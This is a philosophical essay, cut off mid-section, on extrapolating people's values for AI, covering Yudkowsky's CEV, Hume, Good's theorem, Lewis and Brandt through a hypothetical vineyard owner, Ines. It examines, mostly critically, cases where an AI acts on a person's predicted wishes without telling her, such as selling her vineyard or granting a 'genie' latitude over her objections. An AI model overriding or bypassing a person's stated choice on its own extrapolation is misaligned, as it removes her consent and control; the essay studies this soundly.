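# Whether knowledge supplied by an AI can change what a person values, and who consents when values are extrapolated

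## What it means to extrapolate a person's values

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would want if they knew more, reasoned better or had reflected for longer. The idea belongs to moral philosophy, and since the early 2000s it has also figured in discussions of what a very capable AI should do for people. It appeals because people often ask for things because they have their facts wrong, and a helper who simply complies can do them considerable harm.

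Some philosophers use the same thought to explain what is good for someone. On a full-information account, a person's good is what they would want for themselves if they had full and vivid information. *On the limits of idealized values* uses the name "idealizing subjectivism" for a closely related view, that an idealized version of you determines what you should value. The best-known proposal in work on AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), usually called CEV, which he wrote for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He proposed that an AI act on what humanity's extrapolated selves would agree in wanting. An extrapolated self is the hypothetical or simulated version of a person that results from the extrapolation.

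All these views involve giving a person more knowledge, if only in imagination, and then deferring to the result. The dispute is over whether the added knowledge corrects the person's choices or replaces what the person cares about. If it replaces what the person cares about, an AI that defers to the result is serving somebody else's wishes, or nobody's.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, yet in a sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this sense of wanting "volition".

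The essay gives four reasons why it would be wrong to give Fred the box he asked for. Fred would be happier opening B. He would predictably regret choosing A. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along. And he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

The four answers agree in Fred's case, so nobody has to choose between them, but they do not always agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page with a later statement of the theory, gives the example of a vegetarian who would most enjoy the taste of pepperoni. Pepperoni pizza would give that person the most enjoyment, but it would not help them. Regret is also an unreliable guide, because someone whose values have changed will judge the change by their new values and may not regret it.

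A final value is something a person cares about for its own sake. An instrumental preference is one a person holds only because they believe it serves something else they care about. If Fred cares about the diamond for its own sake, his preference for box A is instrumental and rests on a false belief. Fred is an easy case because correcting that belief removes the preference without changing his final value.

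Yudkowsky then considers a much harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need more than a few facts to answer. He would need years of education and new skills, he would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and he might have to become smarter. Different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, and Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of them as himself. Some of Fred's present wishes still carry over without any schooling. For example, he does not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with them.

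### The clauses of CEV

CEV extrapolates everyone's values at once. It consists of several conditions, and Yudkowsky illustrates each of the main ones separately.

"Knew more" covers the earlier example of Fred, who wants the diamond but asks for the wrong box. "Thought faster" covers a person who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week of thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Both conditions look harmless, because the person still wants the diamond or the banana.

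"Were more the people we wished we were" differs from a condition that corrects factual mistakes, because it settles a conflict between two things a person wants. Fred now wants to kill Steve. He claims that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If the AI extrapolates a less hateful Fred, he repudiates the murder and is horrified at his earlier self, so the essay leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Fred already knows where Steve is and what killing him would mean. The extrapolation favors one of his wants over the other, and this is justified by Fred's own wish about what sort of person to be.

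"Had grown up farther together" means the AI should account for other people's influence on you. You would in fact argue with others and learn from them, so the AI should not model the person you would become if you made every decision alone.

The remaining conditions limit what the AI may do. It acts only where the extrapolated wishes converge and support each other. Strength of feeling counts as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak and confused one among 60 per cent. People's wishes also determine which of their desires are extrapolated. The essay's other safeguards mostly concern consent.

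The word "coherent" refers to agreement among many people, but according to an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, people often use the term for a single person as well. For a single person, Arbital lists three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge, with some added self-control. It uses "want*", with an asterisk, for what the person would want after extrapolation, which is a useful reminder that this wanting is hypothetical.

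Yudkowsky describes an idealised process in which someone "inserted new knowledge, had you sit down and think for a year" and then looked at your opinions after you had grown up for fifty years. The process has to start from the person as they are, because asking what a wiser you would count as wisdom presupposes the answer. You can instead ask what you would count as wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to the resulting self, keeping track of how far that self has moved from where you started.

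Defenders of the idea do not accept every change of mind that such a process could produce. A second LessWrong page, on extrapolated volition as a theory of right and wrong, separates valid arguments from "arguments that merely change our minds", such as, at the extreme, a rotating spiral of pixels that in effect hacks the brain of anyone who looks at it. It also argues that a pill that makes you want to kill people would not make killing right. This distinction is meant to reflect which values, and which changes in their values, the person would endorse, meaning approve of on reflection. True information seems to be a permitted way to change someone's mind, though it may not always be.

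### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three quantities for judging how far to trust an extrapolation, and warns that they are ad hoc.

Spread is the unpredictability of what a person would want. You may predictably want a banana tomorrow, or you may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting one because it depends on things that nobody can compute.

Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, you would not want a banana if you got it, but you would complain indignantly that you wanted it if you didn't. Arbital gives the example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioural economics suggest that this example is realistic.

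Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and also how firm the steps were that led to it. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, but the wish would then seem obvious. The Fred who gives up killing Steve is at medium distance. At long distance, the present person would find the wish incomprehensible.

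Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should extrapolate Fred's wishes only a short distance, because people are bad at extrapolating each other and far too fond of meddling in other lives for "their own good". If Fred has heard the friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky does not hold an AI, or "genie", to the same rule, because he thinks humans and genies need different precautions. In his view, a genie that warned Fred about a dangerous wish and then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing would not be helping Fred at all. This gives a machine a lot of latitude, and much of the later disagreement over CEV goes back to it.

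More recent work on AI mostly stops short of adopting CEV in full. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, treats CEV as a historical precursor and does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) also looks past what people choose to an idealised target, but objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down" because its standard of correctness is still what humanity would want, so applying it depends on first solving the extrapolation. Extrapolating a short way beyond what people ask for is now ordinary. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, rejects "naive instruction-following" and asks for care for people's "deep interests and intentions".

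### Ines and her vineyard

Diamonds and bananas are poor test cases for a change of values because people rarely build their lives around them. A hypothetical woman named Ines has built her life around her family's vineyard, and she wants to keep it and stay in the valley where she grew up. An AI could give her any of five things.

1. A soil survey. Ines learns that the lower field drains badly and plants the new vines uphill. A means changes and nothing else does. This is Fred's box.

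2. A forecast that the vines will fail in twenty years. Here a plan changes. Until now, staying in the valley and keeping the vineyard have been one wish for her, and the forecast splits them. She could stay and grow something else, or leave and make wine farther north. Her choice might reveal which of the two she cared about more. It might also settle a matter that had never been settled.

3. Old letters which show that the family's founding story is false. Ines grew up believing that her great-grandparents cleared the terraces by hand. In fact they took them over, already planted, from a neighbour whom they had driven into debt. The belief she loses is one that supported a final value. Perhaps the vineyard always stood for something else, such as loyalty to the people who made it, and then the letters correct a mistake about where that loyalty belongs. Or perhaps she loved the place for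 its own sake and the story only fed the love, which now fades. An observer would see the same thing in both cases, and Ines might not be able to tell them apart either.

4. Vivid acquaintance with lives elsewhere. Ines gets as full a sense as an AI can give her of what it is like to live in a port city, or to spend years on a problem with colleagues she admires. This is not a fact that anyone could write on a card for her. She might come to want something for its own sake that she had never thought of wanting, and that would be a change in her final values.

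5. Ten years of reflection. These could change any of the things above, along with the standards by which she judges such changes. Yudkowsky's idealised process allows for fifty.

The distance of an extrapolation does not indicate how deep these changes are. Ines could read the letters quickly and understand them at once, yet they could undo an attachment that has organised her whole life. A treatment for vine disease might take years of chemistry to explain and change nothing she cares about. Limiting an AI to short-distance extrapolations would therefore not, by itself, rule out changes to her final values.

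### Informing, predicting and simulating

Yudkowsky's list of ways to help Fred mixes two kinds of help. You could advise Fred to ask for box B, or open both boxes and let him look, so that he learns something and makes the choice himself. You could also hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. In those cases his mind hasn't changed, and somebody else has acted on a guess about what he would choose. The difference matters a great deal for Ines, though it hardly matters when a diamond is at stake.

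Suppose first that the AI informs the real Ines by showing her the letters. Her own values may then change, and if her attachment to the vineyard fades, nobody can restore it. She has some protection because she can dispute the letters, ask someone else to check them, or stop reading. She might also prefer not to know. Anthropic makes a similar point about a person with a difficult diagnosis, who may want to talk it through without hearing the odds that a treatment will work.

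The AI could instead withhold the letters from Ines, predict that she would want to sell if she read them, and find a buyer. The real Ines's beliefs and values would stay the same, and only her circumstances would change. If the prediction concerns a means, such as where to plant, the AI is still serving something she cares about. But if the predicted Ines has lost her attachment, the AI is acting on a value that only the predicted Ines holds.

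In CEV, the AI predicts what a person would want rather than informing them. Knowledge is inserted into the person's mind only hypothetically, and the AI "would predict" what the idealised person wants, according to the LessWrong entry. A related but more modest process exists in software. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) builds on a market in which a language model inspects information for sale and decides on the buyer's behalf whether it is worth the price.

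To predict what ten years of reflection would do to Ines, an AI might run a simulation of her so detailed that the simulation is itself a person. That simulated person would read the letters and lose her faith in the family, while Ines herself noticed nothing. Yudkowsky raises this worry and only partly answers it. He points out that people imagine each other all the time without creating anyone, and that CEV may need only broad features of a population, such as 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some proposition. Such statistics are not much use for extrapolating the values of one person like Ines, and he concedes that a ban on conscious simulations might limit accuracy about individuals and might bias the results.

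The cases can also overlap. The AI might predict that Ines would leave and then tell her so. It would again be informing her, though of an odd sort of fact, and hearing it could change her. According to the LessWrong page on the moral theory, if a trustworthy AI tells you that after some thought you would not want to eat cows, you have learned something true about whether eating cows is right. In 2004, Yudkowsky opposed telling people such things. He thought that a CEV that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would hurt them, because people should invent their own philosophies.

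### What Ines could object to

If the AI does one of these things and reports that Ines, properly understood, wants to sell, she could make three quite different complaints.

She could object that selling is not what she values. Did the added knowledge change only her choices, or did it change the final value those choices served?

Ines could protest that the woman who wants to sell isn't her. This objection concerns numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual. Two bottles from the same barrel may taste exactly alike, but they aren't numerically identical. Philosophers also speak of psychological connectedness, the number and strength of direct links, such as memories, intentions and values, between a person at two times. Connectedness comes in degrees, so Ines in ten years might be only weakly connected to Ines now, even if she is numerically the same woman.

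Ines could also object that she never agreed to any of it. Actual consent is permission the existing person gives before or during the process. Hypothetical consent is permission she would give under stated conditions but has not given. Retrospective endorsement is approval the changed person gives afterwards. Writers easily shift from one of these to another. Parfit (2002), lecturing on Kant, interprets him as holding, in part, that we must never treat rational beings in ways to which they could not consent. An AI might meet that standard without asking Ines anything. Anthropic combines actual and hypothetical consent when it describes deception as creating false beliefs that people "haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening".

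The same ambiguity affects CEV. In the 2026 podcast debate *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Shapira maintains that CEV already has enough consent in it. His guest Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that Yudkowsky never properly took humanity's consent into account. They may mean different things by "consent". An AI that does what people would want has something like hypothetical consent by construction, even if nobody has actually consented.

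Actual consent is also complicated. Suppose Ines freely asks for the letters and reads them, and a year later she no longer cares about the vineyard. She agreed to read the letters, but it is much less clear that she agreed to stop caring about the vineyard.

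## The view that knowledge corrects choices and leaves values as they were

Ines could complain that selling the vineyard is not what she values. She would find reassurance in an old philosophical view, on which true information can change how she pursues the things she cares about, but not which things she cares about. If that view is right, an AI that acted on her corrected choices would be serving her own values, however much more it knew than she did.

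The classic argument is in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume held that reasoning either compares ideas, as arithmetic does, or finds out what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the total would not move him otherwise. Knowing that one thing causes another doesn't move anyone who is indifferent to both. Reason therefore cannot motivate anyone by itself, and since only an opposing motive can hold back a desire, reason cannot do that by itself either. Hume called reason "the slave of the passions". He also thought that a desire, unlike a belief, does not represent anything, so it can no more be false than thirst can.

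Philosophers now often make this point using the idea of direction of fit. According to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, beliefs have the function of fitting the world, while desires have the function of getting the world to fit them. If Ines believes that the lower field drains well and it doesn't, she should change the belief. But if she wants the vines to live and they are dying, her desire isn't mistaken, and she should do something about the vines.

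On this view, no fact would by itself oblige Ines to stop caring about the vineyard. That it will never make money matters only if she wants money, and that the work is ruining her back matters only if she cares about her back. *A treatise of humean nature*, which defends a strong version of the view, states the general rule that reasoning can change a desire only if its premises already include a desire.

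This view goes with a simple theory of motivation, which Lewis (1999) states in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988. It holds that desire alone moves us, and that we tend to do what will serve our desires according to our beliefs. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* sets out the common-sense objection that people get out of bed and do the housework without wanting to. Lewis considers a harder case, in which a philosophy department must choose between Neiss, an agreeable old friend of yours, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that would be good. A belief seems to have overcome a desire, but Lewis replies that wanting to hire the best candidate is also a desire, only a cold one. Hume had made much the same point about "calm" passions, which people mistake for reason because they barely feel them.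 If the old family letters persuaded Ines to sell in fairness to the neighbour's descendants, a Humean would say that she already wanted to be fair and had only learned what fairness required.

This view makes consent look easy. If Ines asks for vines for the lower field and a soil survey shows that the field is unsuitable, an AI could order vines for the upper field instead. That departs from her request but gives her what she already wanted. She has not actually consented, though, and she may care about making the decisions on her own land, which a Humean can count as another final desire. So the view supports correcting people's choices, but not necessarily without telling them.

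### The value of a fact

Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats as the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty, expresses this view mathematically. A person has a utility for each outcome, a number for how much they want it, and a probability for each way the world might be. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Lewis's 1996 paper *Desire as belief II* (Lewis 1999) restates in these terms Hume's view that our actions "serve our values according to our credences", or degrees of belief. Learning changes a person's credences but not their utilities.

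On that assumption, one can work out what a piece of information is worth before anyone has it. Let U(x) be the utility of option x, let I be whatever the person would learn, and let E stand for the expected value. Then:

value of information = E[max over x of E(U(x) given I)] − max over x of E(U(x))

The last term is the best the person can expect if they choose now. The term before it is what they can expect if they learn I first and then take whichever option looks best, averaged over everything they might learn.

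Fred is choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond worth 100 to him. He thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is in box A, so choosing box A has an expected utility of 60 and choosing box B has an expected utility of 40. If he finds out where the diamond is before he chooses, he gets 100. Knowing this is therefore worth 100 − 60 = 40 to him.

Learning something before choosing can never lower a person's expected utility, because they can still do what they would have done in ignorance. An option's expected utility now equals the average of its expected utilities after learning, so picking the best option for each possible finding does at least as well, on average, as sticking to one option throughout. The proof is usually credited to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931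 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had written the proof in an unpublished note. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to uncertain evidence.

The theorem applies only when the information is free and learning it does not spoil the outcome, as discovering the plans for one's own surprise party would. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and re-examines what the proof presupposes. For Ines, the presupposition that matters is that the same U appears on both sides of the minus sign, which is easy to overlook because it is built into the notation.

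### When the fact changes the utilities

Ines now rates staying at 10 and leaving at 2. Suppose that after reading the letters she would rate staying at 3 and leaving at 9, and would leave.

| Utilities used | Staying | Leaving | Worth of informing her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines now | 10 | 2 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| Ines after the letters | 3 | 9 | 9 − 3 = +6 |

By her present values, informing her lowers the value of the outcome from 10 to 2, but by her later values, it raises it from 3 to 9. The formula allows only one U and provides no basis for choosing between the two sets of numbers.

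The signs don't depend on the particular numbers. If the letters change only Ines's utilities, the present Ines can never gain by letting her later self choose, because she already picks the option she rates highest. The later Ines can never lose by it, because she too picks the option she rates highest.

Comparing the 10 with the 9 does not show a loss of 1, because utilities have no natural zero or unit. We can shift or stretch a person's whole scale without changing any preference it represents, so we cannot tell whether a 9 for the later Ines is more or less than a 10 for the present one.

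*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual ways of fitting an AI to one person's preferences assume that those preferences are static. It also notes that it is unclear what it means to align an AI with someone whose preferences change.

A strict Humean can answer by using Ines's present utilities. Hume's argument is about what reasoning can do, and letters can also affect people in other ways, as grief and wine can. The AI would give the extrapolated Ines all the true beliefs it could, keep her final desires as they are now, and disregard any change that the letters would merely cause. It would then conclude that she stays. This requires the AI to know which of her desires are final. The Humean also concedes that information can change final values. A defender who doesn't want to concede that has to argue that Ines's values never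 changed.

### Whether Ines's values changed at all

Perhaps staying was only ever a means of honouring whoever made the terraces. Hume gives the example of a man who wants a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent. If someone convinces him that it doesn't, his "longing ceases".

Decision theory can express this without any change in utilities, because it can treat staying if the family's founding story is true and staying if it is false as separate outcomes. Ines may always have rated staying at 10 if the story is true and 3 if it is false, and leaving at 2 if it is true and 9 if it is false. Then the letters changed only a probability, and the formula works again. If she had given the story a 10 per cent chance of being false, staying would have had an expected utility of 9.3. Finding out first would have had an expected utility of 9.9, so the truth would have been worth 0.6 to her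 in advance.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) describes an everyday case of this kind. A voter thinks that a Liberal Democrat victory would be very bad, but views it more favourably after hearing the party's leader explain its policies. The voter now believes that if the party won, one of the less bad results would probably follow.

One can test this reply by asking Ines beforehand whether she would want to stay if the family story were false. If she says she would want to go, the letters have only informed her. If she sincerely says she would stay regardless, then reads them and leaves, the letters have done more than inform her. A defender could still save the view by splitting the outcome of staying into "staying when staying is worthwhile" and "staying when it isn't". This keeps Ines's utilities constant, but everybody prefers the first to the second,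 so an AI would learn nothing about her from that preference.

Ines may well have no answer to the question, in which case the defender can say that her value was vague and the letters made it specific. This fits the claim of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values instead of having them ready-made. A vague value is a range of utilities rather than a single number. If Ines's ratings had been anywhere from 3 to 10 for staying and from 2 to 9 for leaving, her new ratings of 3 and 9 were already within those ranges. If they had been 8 to 10 and 1 to 3, the new ratings fall outside the old ranges, and calling her value vague doesn't help the defender.

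Even in the favourable case, her old value permitted the new one but did not require it. Other letters, or the same letters in a different order, might have led her to settle on staying. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele showed in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible decision theories now available for handling imprecision. The vagueness reply therefore preserves the claim that her value survived, but loses the guarantee that learning more can't make her worse off by her own standards.

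A defender might instead say that Ines was unsure how much she cared. Her ratings of 10 and 2 were estimates, and she learned something about herself from the letters. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of discovering that staying is really worth 3 to her and leaving 9. If her current ratings are averages over what she might discover, then in the other 80 per cent of cases staying must average 11.75 and leaving 0.25. If she finds out before choosing, she can expect 0.8 × 11.75 + 0.2 × 9 = 11.2, compared with 10 if she doesn't. The information is therefore worth 1.2, and the formula works again.

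I think this is the best of the defender's replies, and it comes with a strict condition.

If Ines is learning about her own utilities, her present ratings must equal the average of the ratings she might end up with. A finding may surprise her, but she cannot expect beforehand to be surprised in a particular direction. This condition applies only to her own expectations. An AI that has read the letters can predict which way she will move, just as someone who has looked in the boxes can predict Fred's change of mind. But if Ines knows that nearly everyone who goes through such an experience loses interest in home, and she still rates staying at 10, her 10 is not an estimate of what she would discover.

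The reply also assumes that there is a fact to discover about what Ines values, and that this fact stays the same while she learns about it. One of Lewis's arguments casts doubt on that assumption.

### Desire as belief

Lewis was defending Hume against the idea that a belief about what is good can take the place of a desire. He formulated this idea as the Desire-as-Belief thesis, that a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that they believe it to be good. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that "good" here can mean "would satisfy my considered desires" rather than "objectively good". On that reading, the thesis describes someone like Ines, whose desires follow her beliefs about her own values, so refuting it would also weaken a reply that Humeans want to use.

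Let A be the proposition that Ines stays, and Å the proposition that it would be good if she stayed. P measures her degrees of belief and V measures the strength of her desires, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The shorter version of the argument, from 1996, runs as follows.

1. By Desire-as-Belief, V(A) = P(Å), and this must go on holding whatever she learns.
2. Suppose she learns that A is true. Under the standard Bayesian rule for updating beliefs, her new degree of belief in Å is P(Å given A), so her new desire for A must equal that.
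3. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. This assumption has the name Invariance.
4. It follows that P(Å given A) = P(Å). Her belief that staying would be good must be independent of whether she stays.
5. Ordinary learning destroys that independence. Let A and Å each have a probability of 1/2 and be independent, so that the four combinations of true and false have 1/4 each. Ines now learns that at least one of the two is true. Three combinations remain, with 1/3 each. P(Å) has risen to 2/3, but P(Å given A) is still 1/2, and her desire to stay would have to equal both.

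As Hájek and Pettit (2004) put it in *Desire Beyond Belief*, anyone who obeys the thesis that desiring something amounts to believing it would be good cannot change their mind by the Bayesian rules. Lewis kept the rules and rejected the thesis. If he was right, convincing Ines that selling would be good is not the same as giving her the desire to sell.

The weak point is Invariance. Lewis worked within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where the desirability of a proposition is, on the usual interpretation, how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. Bradley and Stefánsson note that someone who is almost certain to survive the day won't be excited to hear that they will. As a proposition approaches certainty, its desirability moves towards neutral, so Invariance fails in the theory Lewis used. Ines's eagerness to stay might likewise fade simply because she has become sure that she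 can, and an AI that measured her values by her eagerness would misjudge them. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that Lewis's own principles refute an assumption he needs.

Rejecting Invariance isn't enough to defend the simple thesis, because Bradley and Stefánsson give a separate counterexample. In it, your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so according to the thesis your desire to save her is close to 1. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving her alone, so your degree of belief that saving both would be good should be close to 2, which is impossible. The thesis distinguishes only between good and not good, but people also care how good an outcome is.

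Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a version with degrees, on which a rational person desires a thing as much as the goodness they expect from it. He thought that Humeans and their opponents could both accept this while disagreeing about whether people's desires make an outcome good. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, argues in reply that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson think that Broome's thesis survives if the propositions about goodness change their content as the person's desires change. Hájek and Pettit defend the original thesis in a similar way by treating "good" as indexical, like "here", so that what it refers to depends partly on the user's state of mind. Lewis foresaw this move and thought it made the thesis too easy to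 defend, since nothing would then make Å a claim about objective goodness.

Others have tried changing the decision theory. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), Byrne and Hájek strengthened Lewis's result and then suggested that his opponents could escape it by adopting causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause, not by what it is evidence for. In *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010), Williams argues that versions of Lewis's argument can still be made within causal decision theory under certain assumptions, and that the one formulation that blocks them has its own problems.

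Lewis's argument supports the Humean view less than it first seems to. It concerns what rationality requires of desires and beliefs, and even if it were sound, it would not show that reading old letters leaves a person's final desires unchanged. The repairs to the thesis also matter for the idea that Ines was discovering her own utilities, which requires "what Ines values" to refer to the same thing before and after she reads the letters. If the phrase refers to whatever suits her state of mind at the time, the later Ines can be right about her own values without having learned anything about the earlier Ines's. Bradley and Stefánsson allow that the numbers can shift while the ranking of possible worlds from better to worse stays the same. The discovery reply still works in that case, but it fails if the ranking itself has changed.

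### Values whose object does not exist

Another difficulty with the strict policy of correcting beliefs and holding utilities fixed is that it assumes the old utilities still apply to the world as the new beliefs describe it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens when they don't, because the agent's ontology, its model of what exists, has changed. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model may not contain atoms. If it doesn't, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model, even though nobody has changed the goal.

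His solution is to translate the new model's states into those of the old model. Each new state gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by probability where the match is uncertain. To find the translation, he looks for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. If you translate a state into the old model, take a step there and translate back, you should reach roughly the same state as if you had taken the step in the new model. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

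He tried this on a toy example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor turns out to have five positions. In the best of ten runs, a simple search program matched the old right-hand end to the new one, and the translated goal was to stand there, as one would hope.

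The middle position of the new corridor has no clear counterpart in the old one, and the program split it almost evenly between the old corridor's two inner positions. This makes no difference to an agent that wants to be at the end. If the agent had instead wanted to be in the second position from the left, the same translation would score the new second position 1 and the new middle position about 0.5, giving the agent a second-best option that its old goal never contained. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He adds that humans face such crises too, and that somebody should find out how they resolve them.

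Hume had noticed the human version. He allowed that a passion can be called unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, though strictly, he said, only the false judgment is unreasonable. He thought the passion gives way as soon as the person learns the truth. This is convincing for someone who is afraid of a burglar and finds that the noise was the cat. It is less convincing for Ines, who loved the terraces she believed her great-grandparents had cleared. They hadn't cleared them, but the terraces exist and her family has worked them for generations. Her love might end, or it might pass to the land itself, to the relatives who kept it going, or to the neighbour's family, who had the terraces first. Her old rating of 10 doesn't determine how much of that love should pass to each.

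De Blanc's method would leave the value Ines puts on staying at 10. It compares models by what the agent can do and what it will then observe, and the letters change almost none of this, since the slopes are as steep as before and the vines need the same pruning. But the result depends on ignoring who cleared the land, which may have been what Ines cared about. To hold her values fixed, an AI would first have to decide what they were about. It could ask her, but she can hardly answer without learning that the story might be false.

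## The view that a fully informed self knows best what the person should want

Suppose the old letters do change what Ines cares about for its own sake. Many philosophers accept that knowledge can change a person's final values, and they think the informed values have more authority than the uninformed ones. On this view, the AI should go by the ratings Ines has after reading the letters. A strict Humean would have the AI keep using her old ratings.

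Henry Sidgwick gave an early version of this view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He suggested that if we explain what is good in terms of desire, we should ask what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to get it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the idea back to John Stuart Mill, who trusted the preferences of people familiar with both options, and forward to John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

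Sobel gives the example of someone who does not want pineapple but would love the taste. A Humean can reply that this person always wanted pleasant tastes. It is harder to claim that Ines always wanted the satisfactions of research, because she has never known anything like them.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt turned the idea into a procedure. He proposed replacing talk of what is good with talk of what a person would desire after facts and logic had influenced the desire as much as they could. He called the procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", though he did not mean any particular school of therapy. Sennett explains its main elements in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*.

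1. Start with an intrinsic desire, which would persist even if the person put its likely consequences out of mind. This is roughly a final value.
2. Collect what Brandt called "all available relevant information", a phrase that Velleman (1988) examines. By "available" Brandt meant, roughly, what the science of the person's own day accepts and what publicly accessible evidence supports.
3. Have the person bring this information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time.
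4. Keep out other influences, including anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced relaxation. Brandt thought that each of these could bring in somebody else's values.
5. See which desires remain, and whether any new ones have appeared.

Repetition mattered to Brandt because he thought that people acquire many desires by conditioning. A child whose parents scold her for playing may become an adult who cannot bear to relax. She may know that nobody will punish her now, but the association persists. If she reminds herself of this each time the aversion returns, the association should weaken and eventually die out.

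He expected four kinds of desire to be vulnerable. Some depend on false beliefs. Others come from a culture that attaches approval or disapproval to things people have never tried. A third kind comes from generalising from untypical examples, as when someone dislikes all dogs because one bit them. Finally, early deprivation can exaggerate a desire, so that a poor child grows up craving far more wealth than they could use.

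Brandt called a desire irrational if it would not survive this treatment, and rational otherwise. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* quotes his claim that a rational desire "can confront, or will even be produced by, awareness of the truth". He thought that facts and logic were the only standards by which we could criticise a desire without assuming some other value, so a desire that has withstood them is not open to further criticism of that kind. It isn't irrational to have such a desire, but that doesn't mean everyone ought to have it.

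Ines would have to reread the letters many times and picture the neighbour losing the terraces, perhaps while standing on them. If her love faded, Brandt would conclude that it had depended on a false belief. If it survived, he would call it rational. If the AI called the family's conduct shameful, or if Ines gave up the vineyard out of awe at the AI's intelligence, the result would not count, even if everything the AI told her was true.

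Brandt's evidence was that many therapies confront patients with facts and succeed in changing their behaviour. Sennett objects that Brandt separates the factual part of these therapies from the rest. This is a serious objection, because when a therapy combines facts with encouragement and a trusted therapist, its success does not show what the facts would have done alone.

A desire may also survive the treatment only because it is stubborn. Brandt accepted that some desires resist all facts because people learned them so firmly in childhood, and he counted these as rational. Sennett replies that an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends, and still cannot stop drinking, would then have a rational desire to drink. Ines has loved the valley since she was small, and her love might pass the test because she learned it so firmly as a child. Sennett suggests a third category, for desires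 that facts neither strengthen nor weaken. If her love belongs there, Brandt's procedure gives the AI no reason either to keep it or to discount it.

Critics have also objected that enough reminders might weaken almost any conditioned desire, which would make almost every desire irrational. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the reminders would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that "would" still refers to something hypothetical. That is true, but some hypothetical claims have much better evidence than others. An AI that knew how similar facts had affected similar attachments could make a reasonable prediction about Ines.

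### Railton's informed adviser

What a person's informed self wants may be of no use to the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and experienced the joy of proving complicated theorems. The informed self would like a difficult problem to work on, but that desire is a poor guide to what would make the labourer's life go well.

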